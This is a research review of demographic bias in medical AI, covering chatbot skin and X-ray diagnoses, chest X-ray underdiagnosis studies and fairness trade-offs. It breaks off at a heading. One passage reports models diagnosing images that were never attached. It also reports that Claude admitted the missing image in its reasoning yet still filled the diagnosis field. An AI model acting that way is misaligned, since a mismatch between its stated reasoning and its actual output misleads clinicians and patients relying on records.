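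The models also raised false alarms about cancer, whether or not the prompt gave a skin type. When it gave none, ChatGPT listed no cancer among its three diagnoses for 42.5% of harmless lesions (its specificity), and Gemini for 22.9%. Listing three diagnoses makes false alarms more likely, but the lists were still nearly useless for detecting cancer. Of all the lesions, 26% were malignant, compared with 29% of those for which ChatGPT listed a cancer and 27% of those for which Gemini did.

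Patients usually tell a chatbot more than their skin type. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) tested three models on 78 cases that patients had photographed themselves, first with the photographs alone and then with details such as age, sex, skin type, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted. The table shows how often each model's first diagnosis matched one given by either of two dermatologists. A third dermatologist matched one of their diagnoses 58.1% of the time.

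| Model | Photographs only | With patient details |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 34.2% | 39.3% |

Extra details worsened Gemini's results and improved Claude's on every measure. The models received skin type together with symptoms, so the effect of skin type alone is unknown. The differences are also small for a sample of 78 cases, and the dermatologists' opinions may have been wrong, since nobody confirmed them with a biopsy.

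### A description with no image

The effect of a written demographic description is easiest to see when there is no picture. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to diagnose a chest X-ray, a brain scan or a "skin mole", and falsely told them that one image was attached. The prompt either had no description of the patient or began with one of 12, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man", which varied age (32 or 65), sex and race (white, Black or brown). Vohra ran every combination 100 times. The models had to fill in a form, but could leave the diagnosis blank.

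This table shows the most common diagnosis for some of the combinations and how many of the 100 answers gave it. A dash means the model never gave a diagnosis.

| Supposed image and patient | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, no description | – | Pneumonia, 7 | Normal, 6 |
| Chest X-ray, white man, 32 | – | Collapsed lung, 54 | – |
| Chest X-ray, white woman, 32 | – | Sarcoidosis, 53 | – |
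| Chest X-ray, Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 43 | Sarcoidosis, 77 | – |
| Chest X-ray, Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 13 | Sarcoidosis, 77 | Sarcoidosis, 3 |
| Mole, no description | – | Harmless mole, 16 | Harmless mole, 2 |
| Mole, white man, 65 | Melanoma, 94 | Melanoma, 40 | – |
| Mole, Black man, 65 | – | Seborrhoeic keratosis (a harmless growth), 58 | – |

The diagnoses from Claude and GPT-5.4 clearly changed with the demographic description, while those from Gemini, which rarely gave a diagnosis, hardly changed. Claude gave "demographics and classic pattern" as the basis for one answer. However, GPT-5.4 also named sarcoidosis in 53 of 100 answers for young white women, so race only partly explains that diagnosis.

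Vohra points out that these results don't show whether the answers come from a stereotype in the training data or from a sensible use of base rates. Sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and melanoma in older white men, but a sensible use of base rates would not lead to either diagnosis. In the trial described earlier, only about 19% of lesions were malignant even among those that doctors had found suspicious, so melanoma is not the most likely diagnosis for a mole that nobody has seen. Sarcoidosis is rare in every group, and a modest difference in its frequency wouldn't justify naming it in 77 answers out of 100.

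When Vohra replaced "skin mole" with "skin lesion" in the prompt about the 65-year-old white man, Claude went from 94 diagnoses of melanoma to none, and declined to diagnose in all 100 runs. Other paraphrases of the prompt had hardly changed its answers. GPT-5.4 was much less sensitive to this word. In its most affected mole case, a 65-year-old brown woman, it named seborrhoeic keratosis 62 times for "mole" and 65 times for "lesion". An audit that used only "lesion" would therefore have missed Claude's behaviour in this case, and one that used only "mole" would have made it look more general than it was. Vohra tried the change on only one patient description per model.

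Images can go missing in practice, because a hospital's software can fail to attach a scan and still send the patient's details. Some of Claude's unsupported diagnoses would then be hard to catch. In 62 of its 94 melanoma answers, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that there was no image but still entered a diagnosis in the form. Software that read only the diagnosis field would add it to the patient's record, while a person who read only the reasoning would think that Claude had declined to give one.

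These results don't show how much a description matters when the model also has the image, because a clear image could override it. They also cover only three models, and newer versions may behave differently.

### Race in exam questions

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied multiple-choice medical questions that come with images. Text matters a great deal in these questions, since 13 versions of freely available models averaged 54.0% accuracy without the image and 62.6% with it. A sentence about the patient therefore has more scope to change the answer here than when it accompanies a photograph of a mole.

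In one test, GPT-5.4-mini received the scans of a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough. It correctly chose a rare tumour of the blood vessels, citing nodules in both lungs and signs in the liver. When the researchers added only the sentence "The patient self-identifies as Black", the model switched to sarcoidosis and included her race as a reason in its explanation.

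A switch like this could in principle come from using base rates correctly. Suppose a model gives the tumour a 50% chance and sarcoidosis 30%, and sarcoidosis is three times as common in Black patients. Tripling the odds of sarcoidosis relative to the tumour would then put sarcoidosis first. If the scans had made the tumour 90% likely and sarcoidosis 5%, the same adjustment would leave the tumour well ahead. Whether the switch was justified therefore depends on how decisive the scans were. Wang and colleagues treat them as enough to settle the answer, and if that is right, the model gave race too much weight.

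They chose this example because the effect was striking, so it doesn't show how often such switches happen. Two other examples show the same pattern with social details, though in these GPT-5.4-mini received only text. It changed a correct diagnosis of sarcoidosis to tuberculosis when the text included a sentence saying that the patient was uninsured and had little money. In another question, it changed a correct diagnosis of a tapeworm infection of the liver to an amoebic abscess when the text included the patient's need for a Spanish interpreter. That need is a particularly poor clue, since the question mentioned no travel or exposure to infection.

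A larger test took the opposite approach, removing or neutralising a social detail, such as race, occupation or housing, in 302 questions that already contained one. The researchers ran 17 model versions from four families ten times on each pair of original and edited questions. Average accuracy changed by −1.3 percentage points in the Qwen3.5 family and by less than 0.3 points in the other three, including GPT-5.4. However, the researchers kept only questions in which the detail was not needed for the answer, so the small average changes are weak evidence about questions in which a patient's race is informative.

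Some correct answers became wrong when race was removed. Another model checked whether each explanation had used the removed detail, and identified 372 cases involving race, ethnicity or origin. In 69 of these (18.5%), the original answer was right and the answer without the detail was wrong. Some of these changes may be random variation between runs. Others may occur because exam writers often mention a patient's origin when it points to the disease, so relying on it would help a model answer correctly. Wang and colleagues warn that their test does not measure demographic bias.

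A chatbot can also add a demographic detail that the user never gave. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) tested 47 models on medical questions without images. A prompt about diversity, equity and inclusion raised the share of answers with such a detail from 0.7% to 33.1%. Most of these additions were general remarks about a population, and overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, but accuracy was 58% when a model attached the detail to the patient in the question.

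### Darkening a mole

In an article republished by Columbia Gorge News, Mohamed Akrout describes a 2024 study in which his group tested the effect of skin colour in the image itself. They showed GPT-4 a picture of a harmless mole, then darkened the surrounding skin and left the mole unchanged. GPT-4 classified the altered picture as melanoma. Akrout concludes that the model focused on the dark skin and ignored the usual signs of cancer, such as an irregular border.

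The article doesn't name the 2024 study, but it is probably *Assessing the Utility of Multimodal Large Language Models*, which appears to describe a different alteration. In that study, Cirone, Akrout and colleagues tested GPT-4 Vision and an open model, LLaVA, with 20 prompts on three images each. Both models called a harmless mole melanoma when its pigment was darker, according to the results table, which refers to a "darkened lesion", not to darkened surrounding skin.

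The difference matters because a mole's own colour is a legitimate sign. If the researchers darkened the mole, GPT-4 may have responded to a change that could also worry a doctor. If they darkened only the skin, its answer depended on the surrounding skin, possibly because the mole's edge had less contrast, as with the classifiers. The test used very few images. In the same study, GPT-4 Vision recognised melanoma on both light and dark skin, while LLaVA was unsure about it on dark skin. A better test would darken only the healthy skin in many photographs, run each one several times and use a current model.

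### Newer models on light and dark skin

ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both did worse on cancers on dark skin when the prompt gave no skin type. These are their average scores, out of 3, in the experiment by Bhagwat and colleagues:

| Lesions | ChatGPT 5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, types I–II | 1.37 | 2.10 |
| Cancers, types III–IV | 1.45 | 2.09 |
| Cancers, types V–VI | 0.69 | 0.65 |

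Gemini was much better than ChatGPT at naming cancers on lighter skin, but no better on the darkest. ChatGPT scored slightly higher on harmless lesions on skin types V–VI (1.02) than on types I–II (0.78), so dark skin was not harder for it in general. Because the lightest and darkest groups were matched, a different mix of diseases is a less likely explanation for the gap, though the individual cancers may still differ. As with the classifiers, the gap alone doesn't show that the models rely on skin colour.

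In *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.2 whether each of 460 lesions with biopsy results was malignant, with 92 lesions in each of five skin tone groups. They found no significant difference between the groups in F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct.

From the magnified images alone, GPT-5.2 detected 79% and 83% of the cancers in the two darkest groups, but 40%, 38% and 48% in the three lighter ones. The pooled figures were 81% and 42%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The false positive rate was also higher in the darker groups, at 50% against 41%. GPT-5.2 was therefore more likely to call a lesion malignant on darker skin, the same direction as the GPT-4 result. But the lesions may have differed between groups, and nobody altered the skin colour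 in the images to test its effect. The collection also had only six lesions in its darkest shade, so the two darkest groups include few people with very dark skin.

The two GPT-5.2 results are compatible. A model can call more lesions on dark skin malignant and still fail to name the right cancer, and the studies used different kinds of image. A single overall score for each group would hide both patterns.

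Adding example images to the prompt can also change how well a chatbot classifies lesions on light and dark skin. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o classified skin lesions as benign or malignant about equally well on both. When the prompt included example lesions with their diagnoses, GPT-4o did better on dark skin and worse on light skin. The open model OpenFlamingo behaved similarly. A chatbot tested without examples may therefore treat the groups differently once a clinic adds its own. Janizek and colleagues built a method to find which visual features drive such changes, but it needs access to a model's internal numbers, so they could not apply it directly to GPT-4o.

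*Evaluating Sex and Age Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models* reported in 2025 that ChatGPT-4 was about equally accurate across sex and age groups on three skin diseases, while LLaVA-1.6 showed some bias. The images came from HAM10000, which contains mostly light skin, so these results may not hold for people with dark skin.

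## Unequal error rates between groups and where they come from

GPT-5.2 caught a larger share of cancers on darker skin than on lighter skin, but it also had a higher false alarm rate there, so neither rate alone shows which patients it served better. Error rates can differ between groups because the model ranks one group's images less accurately, more often scoring a healthy patient above a sick one. They can also differ when the model ranks both groups equally well but gives one group higher scores overall. With a shared decision threshold, the model then catches more of that group's disease and raises more false alarms. Comparing AUROC between groups detects differences in ranking but not in where the threshold falls within each group's scores.

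### Two groups with the same AUROC

Suppose a model's scores for healthy and sick patients in each group follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, healthy patients score 0 on average and sick patients score 2. In group B, the averages are 0.4 and 2.4. The model calls a patient positive if the score is above 1.

For bell curves of equal width, AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages, which is 2 in both groups:

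$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92$$

The error rates also depend on where the threshold falls among each group's scores. Sensitivity is Φ(2 − 1) = 84% in group A and Φ(2.4 − 1) = 92% in group B, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The false positive rates are 16% in group A and 27% in group B.

The table converts these rates into numbers of patients, assuming 10,000 people in each group, 5% of whom have the disease. In group C, by contrast, healthy patients have an average score of 0 and sick patients only 1.4, so the model is less reliable at ranking sick patients above healthy ones.

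| Group | AUROC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 84% | 16% | 79 | 1,507 |
| B | 0.92 | 92% | 27% | 40 | 2,605 |
| C | 0.84 | 66% | 16% | 172 | 1,507 |

Group B has 39 fewer missed cases than group A and about 1,100 more false alarms. Group B is probably better off if a positive result only means that a radiologist reads the X-ray sooner, but group A may be better off if it means a biopsy. Raising the threshold for group B to 1.4 would give both groups the same error rates without retraining the model.

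No threshold does that for group C. Lowering its threshold to 0.4 would reduce missed cases to 79, the same as in group A, but raise false alarms to about 3,270. Reducing both kinds of error in group C would require a better model or better images.

A model that ranks sick patients above healthy ones can still miss most of them if its threshold is far above their scores. This often happens with rare diseases. *Who Gets Missed in the Tail* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found this problem for uncommon findings on chest X-rays. Changing the methods for computing scores and setting thresholds reduced the share of missed cases from 87% to 74%, which is still poor. The share also fell for the worst-off group by sex, age, race and insurance.

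### The origin of the underdiagnosis finding

Much of the concern about racial gaps in X-ray models goes back to *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), first separately and then on all three combined, a total of 707,626 images. They focused on the "No finding" label, which is positive when the X-ray shows none of the listed diseases, so a false positive is a sick patient whom the model labels healthy. If a hospital used such a model to sort its queue, that patient would wait longer for a doctor.

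The researchers used a single threshold for all patients in each collection. In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three for which they had race and insurance data, the false positive rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black patients, Hispanic patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes. Patients in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women, often had even higher rates. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined collection. In the NIH collection, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, but the test set had only 37 X-rays labelled "No finding" from patients over 80.

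The groups whose illnesses the models missed more often also had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, because a model that was merely noisier for them would make more errors of both kinds. The pattern does rule out noise alone, but any downward shift in a group's disease scores would also produce it, as in group A compared with group B. Such a shift can have a harmless or harmful cause.

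### Objections about prevalence, labels and confounding

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the experiment could not identify the cause. One candidate is a difference in how common disease is. In CheXpert, the share of X-rays with no finding among women varies with both age and race:

| Women in CheXpert | White | Asian | Black |
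|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A model that learns from these X-rays that young women are often healthy will tend to give them higher "No finding" scores, so a shared threshold will misclassify a larger share of the sick ones as healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect unequal error rates even if every disease looked the same in every group. They add that resampling the data or adjusting the thresholds can correct these differences.

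The resampling experiment described earlier supports them, since matching the racial groups on age and disease rates removed most of the gap for "No finding". Glocker and colleagues also tested each hospital's model on the other hospital's X-rays. On the Boston X-rays, the false positive rate for Black patients was 25% whether the model had trained in Boston or at Stanford. On the Stanford X-rays, it was 23% with either model. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from the mix of patients in the test set and not from something the model learned. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because both hospitals are American and their data could have given both models the same bias.

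Bernhardt and colleagues' objection about labels is harder to answer. A computer program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports. When others checked one such program against radiologists, its F1 score for "No finding" was only 0.76. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* also reports a 39.1% disagreement rate between two programs for enlarged hearts in MIMIC-CXR.

Random label errors in test data make a model look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers count as mistakes. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites work that found these errors were most common among the oldest patients in standard chest X-ray collections. If a model seems less accurate for those patients, label errors may be part of the reason.

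Systematic errors in diagnostic labels can hide a model's bias or make a fair model look biased. Suppose doctors underdiagnose a group and record 20 of its 100 sick patients as healthy. A model that copies the doctors calls those 20 healthy and gets a perfect score, while a model that finds the disease in all 100 gets 20 false alarms. Only new labels, from experts or later test results, could show which model is better.

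Bernhardt and colleagues also find a contradiction in the original argument. Interpreting the gap as underdiagnosis by the model means assuming that the test labels are right in every group. But the test X-rays are a random sample of the same collection as the training X-rays, so the training labels would be right too, and the model would have had no biased labels to learn from. This is a strong objection to the claim that the models amplify doctors' errors. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they underdiagnose, since a shortcut or too few training patients from a group could also cause underdiagnosis.

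Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, make the related objection that a gap between two groups may come from something else that differs between them. Insurance, for example, is closely tied to age in the United States. Lotfinia and colleagues found that 81% of X-rays from patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, were of patients aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid. Within hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly by insurance in 116 of their 117 chest X-ray models, but in only 18 when they compared patients in the same age band. The smaller groups made real differences harder to detect, but the median gap also fell, from 8.9 to 6.3 points, when chance alone would produce about 5.4.

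Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues replied to both letters in 2022, and their original paper had already addressed several of these points. They had left Medicare patients out of their main results because Medicare coverage is linked to age. They argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are still desirable when disease rates differ, because a clinic that misses more illness in Black patients disadvantages them even if this happens because the disease is rarer among them. They agreed that doctors' errors had probably got into the labels, and saw this as a reason for concern about the models.

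They also objected to setting a separate threshold for each group. Small groups don't provide enough data to set one reliably, and each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds needed. People's self-reported race can change with age and circumstances. Equalising the rate of missed cases alone is easy but may widen the gap in false alarms, and equalising both can require making the model worse for one group.

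The two sides are partly answering different questions. A sick 30-year-old whom the model classifies as healthy is harmed whatever the cause, and Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the consequences "could be equally detrimental". But the remedy depends on the cause. A new threshold can correct a shift caused by differences in disease rates, but if the labels are biased, the images have to be relabeled.

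### A foundation model and radiologists

Gaps in a model's error rates would matter less if doctors had the same gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists, who independently read the same 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero is a foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many tasks) that learned from chest X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, without disease labels.

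CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with an AUROC of 0.938 for fluid around the lungs, 0.919 for cloudy areas in the lungs and 0.917 for a widened outline of the heart and great vessels. But for all three findings, the share of cases it missed differed more between women and men, old and young patients, and Black and White patients than the radiologists' average did. The gap was especially large between Black women and White men.

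The evidence for the racial gap is weaker than it looks. Only about 5% of CheXpert images come from Black patients. If the 666 test images had the same mix, about 36 came from Black patients, and fewer than that would show any one finding. The paper gives p-values as small as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a comparison of 666 images can't produce. The test probably treated 1,000 random resamples of the same images as independent data. The direction of the result may well be right, but the p-values don't show how certain it is.

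On the much larger MIMIC-CXR collection, CheXzero had higher underdiagnosis rates for women, patients aged 18 to 40 and Black patients. These groups again had fewer false alarms, which suggests a difference in thresholds. A conventional network had larger gaps than CheXzero on this collection but generally smaller gaps on collections from other hospitals, so neither way of training was consistently fairer.

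The researchers also tested CheXzero on 39,053 Spanish X-rays that physicians had labelled by hand. The share of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 of 48 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 of them. For breathing tubes in the neck, the model missed every case in one of these age groups and none in the other. Only 163 X-rays across all ages showed such a tube, so some of the largest gaps probably come from a handful of patients.

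In the comparison with a probe described earlier, three other radiologists judged patients' sex from X-rays well, age much less well, and race barely better than chance. The probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78. The researchers also stated the patient's group in the text prompt, which narrowed the gaps for some findings but not for others, such as pneumonia.

### How 117 models differ by race

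Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether racial gaps in X-ray models usually come from ranking or from thresholds. They trained a simple classifier on each of nine public encoders for each of 13 findings, giving 117 models. They gave each model a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in a validation set. They defined a model's gap as the rate in the highest racial group minus the rate in the lowest.

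The table gives the median gaps across the 117 models within each of the two hospitals that record race. The last column gives the number of models with a significant difference.

| Hospital and measure | Median gap | Gap expected by chance | Significant in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 models |
| Stanford, AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 models |
| Boston, false positives per 100 | 12 | 4 | 107 models |
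| Stanford, false positives per 100 | 6 | 3 | 54 models |

The table includes a chance column because the highest of several estimates always exceeds the lowest, even if the model performs equally well for every group. How researchers estimate chance matters a lot because patients often have several X-rays, which tend to get similar scores. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, a test that treated each X-ray as independent found a significant difference in false positives 52% of the time. A test that resampled whole patients found one 5% of the time, the expected rate. Some published gaps may therefore be smaller than they appear. For example, the confidence intervals in the 2021 underdiagnosis study came from five training runs tested on the same patients, so they don't account for how the results would vary with different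 test patients.

A non-significant difference in AUROC can still be real. For the typical Boston model, the gap had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant, even before any correction for the number of tests, so a model with an AUROC of 0.85 for one group and 0.78 for another could have shown no significant difference. The study is good evidence that differences in AUROC by race are usually not huge, but weaker evidence that there are none.

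The figures for patients under 40 in Boston resemble those for groups A and B. Among White patients, the typical model caught 70 of 100 cases and raised 28 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. Among Hispanic patients, it caught 50 and raised 13. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the average scores of patients with and without the finding are about 1.1 standard deviations apart in both groups, but Hispanic patients' scores are about half a standard deviation lower.

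In Boston, the racial group with the fewest false positives also had the most missed cases in 60 of the 117 models, compared with about 29 expected by chance. Hispanic patients had the fewest false positives in 89 models. At Stanford, Black patients most often had both the fewest false positives and the most missed cases. These results agree in direction with the 2021 finding of underdiagnosis, but the differences in missed cases were not significant in any model at either hospital, probably in part because only a small share of X-rays show a given disease.

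Across both hospitals combined, 40 of the 117 models had a significant racial difference in AUROC, although none did within either hospital. All the Hispanic patients and most of the Black patients came from Boston, while most of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so a difference between the hospitals looked like a difference between races.

Changing the encoder hardly affected the gap in false positives. The median gap within hospitals was 9.6 per 100 with encoders pretrained on equal numbers of images from each racial group, and 9.3 with an encoder with random weights. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore advise developers to examine the threshold before they retrain a model. They didn't test ways to adjust it, though Lotter's separate thresholds for different X-ray views narrowed an underdiagnosis gap.

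Findings for race may not apply to other attributes. AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models, so changing the threshold alone would not equalise performance by age. For skin photographs, performance did not differ significantly by skin type on any measure in any of eight models, but the groups were so small that an AUROC gap of about 0.07 could have gone undetected.

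### Calibration and equal error rates

A shift in scores can come from a model that works as its developers intended. Suppose that the signs of disease in an image are equally informative in groups A and B, but that 5% of group A and 10.5% of group B have the disease. A calibrated model therefore gives a patient in group B a higher score than a patient in group A with the same signs. In the earlier example, the increase is 0.4, and a score of 1 means a 5% risk of disease in both groups. The model flags everyone whose risk is above 5%, which gives false positive rates of 16% in group A and 27% in group B.

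Raising the threshold for group B to 1.4 would equalise the error rates, but the model would then flag patients in group B only if their risk was above 10.5%. A patient with an 8% risk would get a follow-up test in group A but not in group B.

This conflict is general. In 2017 Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that holds for any yes-or-no test, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates. It links the false positive rate (FPR) to the base rate p, the sensitivity and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of positive calls that are correct:

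$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times\text{sensitivity}$$

If a test has 80% sensitivity in two groups and 30% of its positive calls are correct in both, its false positive rate has to be about 10% in a group where 5% of people have the disease and about 21% in a group where 10% do. Under these conditions, the false positive rates can be equal only if the disease is equally common in both groups or the test gives no false positives.

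*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves a similar result for scores. The core of it is short. If a model is calibrated within a group, the average score in that group equals the base rate. Writing m₁ for the average score of the sick patients and m₀ for that of the healthy ones,

$$p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0 = p \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{m_0}{1-m_1}$$

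If m₁ and m₀ are the same in two groups, the right-hand side is the same, so the base rates must be too. The only exception is a perfect model, which scores every sick patient 1 and every healthy patient 0, making the fraction undefined.

In the Boston data from Glocker and colleagues, their model wrongly called 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays normal, compared with 19% for White patients. But when it called an X-ray normal, it was wrong slightly less often for Black patients, about 36% of the time against 39% (calculated from their published rates). More of the Black patients' X-rays really were normal, 36% against 29%. The model therefore disadvantages Black patients if it is judged by its missed cases, but White patients if it is judged by how far a "normal" result can be trusted.

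*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) explains that ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups, whereas developers have to enforce equal error rates. Calibration also matters more when a doctor reads the score and decides what to do. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that there may then be no fixed threshold, and so no single set of error rates to equalise. When software sorts a queue automatically, the error rates at its threshold determine who waits.

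A model doesn't stay calibrated when it moves to a hospital with different disease rates. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness* (2026) found in tests on non-medical data that such a change can make scores too high or too low by different amounts in different groups. If the model in the example moved to a hospital where 5% of both groups had the disease, a score of 1 would still mean a 5% risk in group A but only about 2.3% in group B. Raising group B's threshold to 1.4 there would equalise the error rates and the risk at which the model flags patients, because both groups would have the same base rate.

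## What happens when clinicians and the public rely on the models

A model's error harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Suppose a model calls a melanoma on dark skin a harmless mole. If a doctor overrides the model and orders a biopsy, the error does no harm. If the doctor accepts the result, or the patient uses the model at home and never sees a doctor, the cancer keeps growing until someone looks again. The opposite error can send a healthy patient for a biopsy, causing some worry and leaving a scar.

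Researchers have studied each step on this path in a different way:

| Step | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|
| A doctor or model misreads the image | Mostly quizzes and test collections, with few studies of real patients |
| Someone accepts or overrides the model's answer | Mostly online experiments with photographs |
| A doctor orders a biopsy or refers the patient | Doctors' stated choices in an online experiment |
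| The patient gets a late diagnosis | Hospital and registry records, which rarely show the reason |
| The patient survives or dies | Cancer registries |

Only the last two rows describe what happened to real patients, and they mostly predate AI tools, so the link between a model's error and a patient's outcome is an inference. The review *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics* found that studies report on doctors' confidence and decision-making far more often than on patient outcomes.

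### Doctors with an AI assistant

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* tested how doctors use a model's advice. Groh and colleagues recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians from 39 countries. The 364 photographs showed 46 diseases, mostly rashes such as eczema and Lyme disease, and were spread almost evenly across the Fitzpatrick skin types. For each photograph, a doctor typed up to three diagnoses without knowing the patient's history, then saw an AI suggestion, which they could ignore, add to their list or put first.

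The researchers randomly gave each doctor one of two models. One was a real network that was right 47% of the time and about equally accurate on every skin type. The other simulated a better future model by replacing 65% of that network's wrong answers with right ones, which raised its accuracy to 84%.

Without help, dermatologists listed the correct disease for 38% of the photographs and primary care physicians for 19%, and both groups were four points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. On the eight most common diseases in the set, the model that was 47% accurate raised the share of correct first diagnoses from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary care physicians. With the model that was 84% accurate, primary care physicians did four points better than dermatologists working alone.

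The 47% model also widened the gap in primary care physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin by five points, from about three points. Their accuracy rose on both, but less on dark skin. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. Since the model was about equally accurate on all skin types, the extra gap probably came from how the physicians used its advice. Groh and colleagues propose that a model's suggestion prompts doctors to consider diseases they can't rule out, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. In the study's survey, according to The Hospitalist, 67% of primary care physicians and 33% of dermatologists felt they had too little training in diagnosing non-white patients. This fits the explanation, which the experiment didn't test.

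Doctors gave up a correct first diagnosis for a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases, but primary care physicians had few correct diagnoses to give up. Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of their first diagnoses by 1.2 percentage points. If they were right about 13% of the time on those photographs too, they lost nearly a tenth of their correct answers, although a drop this small could be due to chance.

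The layout of the screen affected diagnostic accuracy more than the patient's skin tone did. Moving the "Update my top prediction" button from the top of the list to the bottom lowered the accuracy of top-ranked diagnoses by 12 points for dermatologists and 7 for primary care physicians, because they ranked the model's suggestion first less often.

### Biopsies and referrals

Doctors in the experiment also said whether they would order a biopsy. The most worrying result was for cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a cancer that can look like eczema. Both dermatologists and primary care physicians chose to biopsy it significantly less often on dark skin. Dermatologists chose a biopsy more often on dark skin for eczema and for pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash. If doctors do the same in their clinics, patients with dark skin get more unnecessary biopsies and fewer that could find a cancer.

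Primary care physicians were 4.4 percentage points more likely to refer dark-skinned patients than light-skinned patients to a dermatologist. This could make up for some of the physicians' lower accuracy on dark skin, if the patients can get appointments.

The doctors made these choices on a website, from one photograph and with no patient to question. They made them before seeing the AI suggestion, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have changed who got a biopsy. The suggestions did help dermatologists recognise the lymphoma. Dermatologists gave it as their leading diagnosis in 18% of cases without help, 26% with the 47% model and 31% with the 84% model, with almost no increase in false positives.

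### Lay people and physicians with a more accurate model

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Each member of the public classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or a harmless mole. Half of the photographs in the pool showed dark skin (types V–VI) and half showed melanomas. The physicians typed their diagnoses of rashes and other skin conditions, as in the earlier experiment.

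The researchers trained their models to perform equally well across skin tones. For the melanoma task, this reduced the model's gap in accuracy between light and dark skin from 9.1 points to 2.1. They also chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 10 of the 12 shown to each lay person and about 79% of those shown to physicians.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people's accuracy | 69.7% | 75.8% |
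| Lay people's gap between light and dark skin | 3.2 points | 1.7 points |
| Physicians' first diagnosis correct | 11.5% | 33.0% |
| Physicians' gap between light and dark skin | 4.6 points | 2.9 points |

These figures come from the 2025 preprint. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. The abstract, on a Stanford University page, reports the same numbers of participants and smaller gaps for both groups, but no accuracy figures. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the lead author gives a gain of about 13% from correct advice and a loss of about 21% from wrong advice, which match the preprint.

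The gap for lay people shrank by 47% with AI, but that figure is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the gap was 0.9 to 5.7 points without AI and −0.7 to 4.1 with it, so the two overlap widely. The physicians' gap was not statistically significant with or without AI. The preprint's results section gives that gap as 4.6 points without AI and 2.9 with it, while its discussion gives 4.5 and 2.7. There is some evidence that the AI narrowed the gap for lay people, but only a hint that it narrowed the gap for physicians.

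Most of the lay people's improvement came from harmless moles, on which their accuracy rose by 11.1 points. Because there were equal numbers of moles and melanomas, the overall gain of 6.1 points means that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about 1 point. The AI therefore mainly reduced false alarms, while lay people missed almost as many cancers as before. That would spare some people a needless appointment but do little for patients whose melanoma looks harmless to them.

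### When the advice is wrong

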